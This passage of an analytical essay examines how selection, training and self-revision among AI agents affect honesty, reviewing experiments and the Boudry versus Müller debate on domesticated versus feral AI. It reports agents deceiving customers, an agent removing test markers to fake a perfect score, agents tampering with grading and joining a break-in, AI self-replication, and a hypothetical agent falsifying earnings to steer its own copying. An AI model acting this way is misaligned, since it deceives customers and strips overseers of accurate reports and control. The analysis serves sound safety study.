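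About 35 percent of beliefs ended up deceptive when test scores were unrelated to real value, and none did when the two matched perfectly. Stronger selection brought the population to its final state sooner but hardly changed the share of deceptive beliefs, at least when no new beliefs appeared.

In another version, only 10 percent of beliefs came from a group designed to be mostly deceptive, yet 32 percent of the final beliefs were deceptive. The increase is smaller than these figures suggest, because beliefs from the other groups could also be deceptive. Better tests alone reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell. Combining better tests, new questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs and a supply of new beliefs reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points without lowering scores.

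Harris models the problem mathematically. If an AI's reproductive success is the sum of its usefulness and its skill at fooling evaluators, selection increases both. Harris assumes the two are independent, so a program that deceives well is no better or worse at designing useful successors. A link between them could slow the rise of deception or speed it up.

### Which premises the experiments test

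| Experiment | What changes | True by design | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Which prompts survive | Profitable agents leave more copies (premise 1), copies inherit most of the prompt (3), the rules stay fixed (5) | Whether random rewriting produces stronger competitors (2) through steps that pay (4) |
| El and Zou | The model's internal settings | The model keeps what it learns (3), the audience's tastes stay fixed (5) | Whether the model produces harmful messages (2) that the audience prefers (4) |
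| Ying and colleagues | One agent's instructions | Lying is possible (2), the agent keeps its new instructions (3) | Whether an agent can tell from one result what would win (4) |
| Eicher | Which sets of beliefs survive | High scorers leave more copies (1), deceptive beliefs exist (2), descendants inherit beliefs (3) | How far an imperfect test favors harmful beliefs |

None of these experiments tests premise 1, that agents with more resources grow more, which is the premise with the weakest evidence from real firms. Eicher's experiment and the one by Pilgrim and colleagues build the premise into their rules. In the other two, winning brings an agent no money, customers or copies.

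How the change could be stopped depends on whether it comes from selection, training or self-revision. A developer who trains a model on sales can see what the training rewards and add a penalty for false claims. An agent that revises its own instructions leaves a text that people can read. Selection among agents can reduce accuracy even if no developer wants that and no agent has noticed the advantage of being less accurate. In the token market, anyone who checked the answers would have seen the problem, but inspecting each agent for bad intentions would have revealed nothing.

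### How the speed compares with firms and organisms

In the accuracy market, a population of 20 agents more than doubled its accuracy, though only about 19 agents went bankrupt and were replaced per run. In the token market, about 50 agents were replaced per run, and in eight of the ten runs all the final agents descended from just one of the 20 founders.

On average, the leading founder's descendants grew from 5 percent of the token market to 93 percent, so the other lineages shrank relative to them by about 20 percent per round. At that rate, a type would fall from 99 percent of a population to 1 percent in about 40 rounds. The honest insurer with a handicap of 1 percent a year would take 920 years to fall that far. The 20 percent estimate is probably too high, because luck matters a great deal among 20 agents. In the neutral condition, the leading founder's descendants reached 32 percent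 by chance alone.

Unsuccessful types disappeared almost at once, as on the antibiotic plate, mostly because of the market's rules. If the agents had started with 10,000 units instead of 1,000, none in the accuracy market could have gone bankrupt within 25 rounds, so selection would not have begun. Real firms often have savings, loyal customers or patient investors, which give them time in the same way.

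Training and self-revision needed even fewer steps. El and Zou's models changed after one pass through the training examples, and Ying and colleagues' agents changed after one rewrite. These results suggest that deliberate change would usually outpace selection among AI agents, much as in the American factories, where most productivity growth came from changes within plants.

The token market changed fast but did not reach competitive equilibrium. In the last round, the average agent still spent 60 units more than it earned, so an agent that wrote less would have had an advantage. A longer run might not settle completely either. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), simulated users copy the AI assistants of more successful users, with occasional random changes. The population keeps fluctuating around a typical mix instead of settling on one type.

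### Reputation, warranties and liability

Customers in the token market could not leave an agent that gave wrong answers, and clients in Ying and colleagues' simulation never found out that a winning bidder had lied. Other simulations include some of these consequences for wrong answers and lies.

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write product listings in a crowded market. Even when told to be honest, the models invented 63 to 80 percent of the features they added. They fabricated very little when a merchant's product differed from its rivals'. Lowering a merchant's rating after complaints reduced its sales but barely changed what the merchant wrote.

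Merchants became much more honest when software also reminded them, after their rating fell, to reconsider what they had changed. When the merchants kept a lasting memory of the reminder, the share of invented features fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. If dishonest merchants sold less and went out of business, honesty could spread as terse prompts did, even if no merchant learned. Yang and colleagues did not replace unsuccessful merchants, so their results cannot show whether it would.

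Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested whether a warranty would reduce cheating by sellers. Sellers earned $4 on an honestly sold high-quality product and $6 on a counterfeit, a low-quality product sold as high-quality. With customer ratings alone, an average run had 46 counterfeit sales. When sellers could also offer a warranty, staking $8 that they would lose if their claim proved false, the average fell to 14, and both sellers and buyers did better. When messages about a price war put sellers under pressure, the warranty barely reduced cheating, although sellers and buyers still did better with it.

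Every seller in the ratings-only market planned to cheat near the end, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. Short experiments with a known last round may therefore understate how well reputation works in a market that continues indefinitely.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied markets in which experts know what a customer needs and can overcharge or provide too little. When each customer met an expert only once, trade mostly collapsed unless the experts were required to solve the customer's problem. Over 16 rounds, low prices attracted customers but fraud continued, and letting customers recognize individual experts had small and inconsistent effects.

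Experts instructed to maximize everyone's combined welfare rarely cheated, but in the single-meeting markets they attracted customers by charging ruinously low prices. They could keep doing this because Erlei and Meub's experts could not go bankrupt. These experiments don't show whether such values would survive in a market that removed agents for losing money but also punished fraud.

The final averages from Pilgrim and colleagues' markets allow a rough estimate of the fine for errors that would make accuracy more profitable than saving tokens. Agents in the accuracy market wrote 283 more tokens per answer than those in the token market and were right 84 percentage points more often. If each token cost one unit, the fine would have to exceed 283/0.84, or about 340 units. Customers would also have to pay more than about 460 units per answer, or even the accurate agents would go bankrupt.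 If customers discovered only one error in ten, the fine would have to exceed about 3,400 units.

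## What copying and foresight change for AI agents

Many of the frictions that slow firms down arise because firms are made up of people. Gwern Branwen asks why exceptional companies don't copy themselves until every business descends from one highly efficient company of 50 years ago. Branwen answers that a company cannot replicate itself because its people are not interchangeable parts, and that it may even fail to reproduce itself over time, so it ages. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) quotes this answer and argues that a company whose workers and managers were all AI would escape the problem.

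### Companies made of copies

A company staffed by AI agents could copy its best engineer a million times, including skills the engineer could never write down. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and give each copy a different project. Deep training would become worth paying for because the copies would share the cost. If training one expert costs $10 million, running a thousand copies brings that down to $10,000 per expert. A central AI could then combine what all the copies learned from their work and send out improved copies.

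Patel gives this picture only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right, but parts of it already exist. Lo and Zhao (2026) describe in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* how OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. The agents shared their intermediate findings, built on the promising ones and solved the problem in about 88 hours.

Copying improves heredity most inside a company, where good practices would no longer disappear when a manager leaves, as often happened in the Indian textile plants. An owner who trusts few people could also have copies of one trusted AI manager run every plant. Heredity improves less between companies. Patel expects software and data to become a company's main protection against rivals. General Motors could create AI engineers as good as Tesla's, but it could not get Tesla's self-driving model, or the driving records behind it, without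 theft. A successful company would therefore spread its habits mainly by growing. This makes it more plausible than it is for today's firms that agents with more resources grow more, which is premise 1 of the equilibrium argument.

AI developers share many improvements. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that this sharing mixes the lines of descent and weakens natural selection. If one insurer's faster way of settling claims reaches all the others within a month, that insurer has little time to outgrow them. But a profitable deception can spread the same way, so sharing slows the replacement of honest companies but also makes it easier for them to become dishonest.

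Exact copying also removes the variation that selection acts on, and merging has a similar effect because all the new copies start with the same lessons. Somebody therefore has to introduce differences on purpose. Engineers, or AI systems that design their successors, can make large changes with some idea of the result, so they can reach peaks that small random changes would miss. They also decide which variants exist, so premise 2 depends on what they are willing to try.

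Shorter generations don't speed up selection among agents whose income limits their growth. Improving agents directly, instead of waiting for the better ones to multiply, speeds up adaptation more than shortening generations does.

Patel also expects conflict within the company to disappear, because copies of one AI would all work toward the same end. No copy would call a new tool useless to protect its pay, as the cutters in Sialkot did. But this holds only if the copies share goals as well as an origin. An insurer that scored some copies on sales and others on keeping claims low could still create conflict between them.

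Patel thinks conflict between the AI workers and the shareholders would get worse, because the workers would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know almost nothing. Agents that cooperate easily with one another may also cooperate against the people who run them. Lo and Zhao report that in the 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which agents tampered with their grading, about 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

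If copying works this well, few companies may be left to compete. Ronald Coase explained firms as a way to avoid the costs of dealing in markets, so a company whose internal communication cost almost nothing could grow enormous. Patel doubts that one company would have to absorb the whole economy, and draws on Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which treats markets as an outside check on a company's internal planning. A company can plan efficiently to make something customers no longer want, and learn of the mistake only from its losses. A huge company without serious rivals might go a long time without losses, so it could keep a costly value or a bad habit that a smaller company could not afford.

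### Blind, learned and self-directed adaptation

Lo and Zhao compare three ways for a population to adapt after its environment changes. In blind, or Darwinian, adaptation, individuals never change, and the better ones multiply. In learned, or Lamarckian, adaptation, individuals also improve during their lives and pass the improvement on. In self-directed adaptation, individuals first create and test variants of themselves and keep the best, and then they also learn.

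In the model, each individual chooses between two actions. One of the actions succeeds in each generation, and individuals that chose the other leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action equals the probability that the action succeeds. In the main example, the first action's probability of success rises permanently from 40 to 60 percent. One individual in 10,000 already chooses it 60 percent of the time, and all the others still choose it 40 percent of the time. Lo and Zhao then count the generations until the population has recovered 99 percent of the growth it loses through outdated behavior:

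| Type of adaptation | What happens in each generation | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Individuals with the new behavior multiply faster | 145 |
| Learned | The others also close 10 percent of their gap to the best behavior | 22 |
| Self-directed, one variant | Before learning, they make a change that closes up to half of the gap | 6.2 |
| Self-directed, ten variants | They test ten such changes and keep the best | 3.9 |

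Blind adaptation takes so long mainly because the right behavior starts out rare. If nobody had it, selection in this model would never produce it, but learning would still take only about 22 generations.

Each extra variant helps less than the one before. Since no single change closes more than half of the gap, the population needs at least three generations no matter how many variants it tests. Tests also cost money, and if each one cost as much as a generation of learning, testing one variant per generation would be the cheapest way to adapt in the long run.

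These results assume favorable conditions, in which every variant moves in the right direction, though by an uncertain amount, and an evaluator always picks the best one. Real firms are often unsure which direction is right and which change worked. In this example, learning beats blind selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 8 percent of the gap per generation. The table also measures time in generations rather than days, and a generation lasts longer if an agent has to test its variants one after another.

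### Fast progress toward the wrong target

When Lo and Zhao let the evaluator target the wrong behavior, the agents approach that behavior just as quickly, and testing more variants only makes them reach it sooner. Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. One agent was supposed to stop claiming to have used tools it had not used. It got a perfect score by removing the markers the test relied on to detect such claims.

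Natural selection can eventually correct a wrong target, because individuals with the right behavior still leave more offspring. But small errors take longer to correct than large ones. Suppose the right figure is 60 percent, the evaluator's target is 50 percent, and all but one in 10,000 individuals follow the target. The lineage with the right behavior needs about 460 generations to make up half the population, or about 1,800 if the target is 55 percent.

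A company may also deliberately choose a target that differs from what the market rewards. An insurer can require every new version of its agents to pass a test of honesty, and search will then find honest agents as efficiently as it would have found ruthless ones. If the rule reduces the company's growth by 1 percent a year, competition works against the rule only through selection among firms, which takes centuries. Self-directed adaptation therefore gives whoever sets the test a great deal of power. It brings agents quickly to competitive equilibrium only if the test selects for what the market rewards.

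### What exact copies preserve

Copying preserves an agent's values along with its skills. A human company can lose its founders' values as its staff turns over, but an insurer that stores an honest AI agent can restore it decades later. If every copy is exact and nobody modifies the agents, the thousandth copy will be as honest as the original.

Copies share weaknesses too. In Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation, a lineage whose members all make the same choice dies out the first time that choice fails. If the choice succeeds 90 percent of the time, the lineage has a 12 percent chance of lasting 20 generations. If a tenth of the members make the other choice instead, some of the lineage always survives.

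For AI agents, the shared failure might be a security flaw that lets an attacker stop every copy at once. A company could protect itself without changing the copies' values by running them on different software or in different markets. But if the flaw is in the model itself, the company may need a second model, whose values may differ from the first one's.

### Agents that see erosion coming

An agent that could foresee the loss of its values might try to prevent it. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI would make it possible to lock in values for a very long time. Computers can store a detailed description of a set of values and correct errors in it. If each stored copy has a one in a thousand chance of an error at a given place, the majority reading of three copies is wrong there only about three times in a million, and regular repairs keep errors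 from building up. An institution run by AI could also store the original system and consult a fresh copy of it whenever later versions disagreed about what the values required. Finnveden and colleagues thought such an institution could last for millions of years or longer if it were backed by most of the world's economic and military power.

A new and more capable agent may not act on a value even if it has a perfect record of it. This is the main issue in a dispute over whether values and competition will "decouple", meaning that competition would stop influencing which values agents hold. Writers who expect decoupling rely on a version of the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents can use ruthless methods now and serve their values later. Skeptics reply that careful agents are at a disadvantage because they need to check each successor's values.

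In an invented example, careful agents check every new version and grow in number by 9 percent a year. Careless agents skip the checks and grow by 10 percent, but each year 2 percent of those that still hold the group's original values lose them. Careless agents with the original values therefore grow by only 7.8 percent a year, so those values spread more slowly than the careful agents' values. But the careless group as a whole outgrows the careful one, and a growing share of the population has values that nobody chose.

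Checking holds a company back more when its agents have to change often, because new versions need checks and exact copies do not. If a check takes a month, a company that upgrades once a year runs an outdated version for a twelfth of the time, while one that upgrades every two months does so for half the time. Values should therefore be hardest to preserve while the technology is improving quickly.

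Finnveden and colleagues' longest timescales also require the institution to be powerful enough to defeat its rivals. Such an institution would preserve values by ending the competition that the equilibrium argument relies on, and it would preserve a dictator's values as faithfully as good ones.

### Domestication or natural selection

The effect of competition on AI also depends on who decides which systems multiply. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, but they reject Dan Hendrycks's conclusion that natural selection will make AI selfish. Dogs meet the same conditions, but breeders decided which dogs had puppies and rejected those that attacked people, so most dogs became friendly.

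In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) calls an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this test AI is still domesticated, because companies decide which models to develop and release, and their customers want models that are helpful and safe. Boudry adds that fierce competition can make products safer, as it has in aviation. But aviation is a favorable example, because plane crashes are widely reported, while an insurance customer may never find out about being deceived.

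Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, are less reassuring in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control weakens. They believe current research is pushing AI toward ecosystem scenarios. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarizes two of their reasons for concern. Developers select AI for intelligence, which helps it escape control, whereas farmers bred animals for traits that did not help the animals escape. Any imperfect control also favors whatever can evade it, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

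Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, May 2026) and in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He pointed out that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. That is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only choose moves.

Müller and colleagues also argued that no single breeder is in charge once thousands of users can copy and modify an open model. Even if its developer selects for obedience, a social media platform may later select for whatever keeps people watching. Boudry replied that this is still breeding, just as dog breeders with different tastes produced many kinds of dog. In his view, if some people breed harmful AI, the harm comes from human aims, as it does when tobacco companies make cigarettes more addictive.

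The two sides continued the argument in a scientific journal in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, say that people can judge a complex AI system only by its behavior, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if an agent fails disastrously in one case out of 100,000, there is a 90 percent chance that 10,000 tests will show no such failure, yet a million customers would experience about ten. Müller and colleagues also cite research in which AI systems exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorization.

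In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that people will probably have to judge AI from the outside and that this carries some risk, but he notes that animal breeders worked this way for thousands of years. He also denies that language models truly deceive anyone, because a model's future copies do not depend on whether its deception succeeds.

Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous and want to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. They disagree mainly about how close that danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

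### An owner who looks only at profit

The distinction is hardest to apply when an owner chooses which agents to copy without looking at how they behave. Suppose an insurer's owner runs 1,000 sales agents, and one of them earns 5 percent more than each of the others because it hides the gaps in its policies. Each month the owner replaces all the agents with new copies, in proportion to what each agent earned. After about 12 years, half of the agents are deceptive. If the owner instead fills every position with copies of the top earner, every agent is deceptive after one month, unless an honest agent earns the most by chance. An agent that can plan might work out before making any sales that deception earns more.

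This is domestication by Boudry's definition, because the owner controls reproduction throughout. Domestication doesn't protect honesty here, though Boudry could fairly blame the owner's desire for profit. Breeders kept dogs friendly because they noticed when dogs bit people. In this case the customers suffer the harm, and the owner sees only the earnings.

Agents may deceive customers even if they have no goals of their own. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models take their goals from users' prompts and lack an evolved drive to survive or dominate. *Instrumental succession* similarly explains models' apparent attempts at self-preservation as imitation of human behavior in their training text. If both are right, an agent told to maximize profit has no selfish motive to deceive customers, but it still has the owner's motive. Boudry's point about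 future copies also fails in this case, since the number of copies depends on what each agent earns. Terse prompts spread through Pilgrim and colleagues' token market in the same way, although no agent knew how the market paid.

The example is also a problem for Müller and colleagues' argument. They are right that people who judge agents only by results can breed a trait without knowing it. But selection for profit does not generally favor agents that escape control. An agent that ignores its orders or moves to another company's computers earns its owner nothing, so the owner stops copying it.

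The main exception is an agent that can falsify its accounts. If it earns $100 and reports $110, the owner will copy it instead of an agent that truthfully reports $105. The agents that write the reports then begin to take control of copying from the owner. The owner could prevent this by comparing the reports with the money in the bank, but that would not reveal whether an agent had deceived customers.

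An owner who began to read the agents' conversations could restore a saved honest version of the agents within a day, while no dog breeder could bring back a lost breed that quickly. But the owner would have to keep reading the conversations. In Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AI, people can establish good behavior by controlling which systems spread, but the behavior fades after they lift the controls unless something else rewards it.
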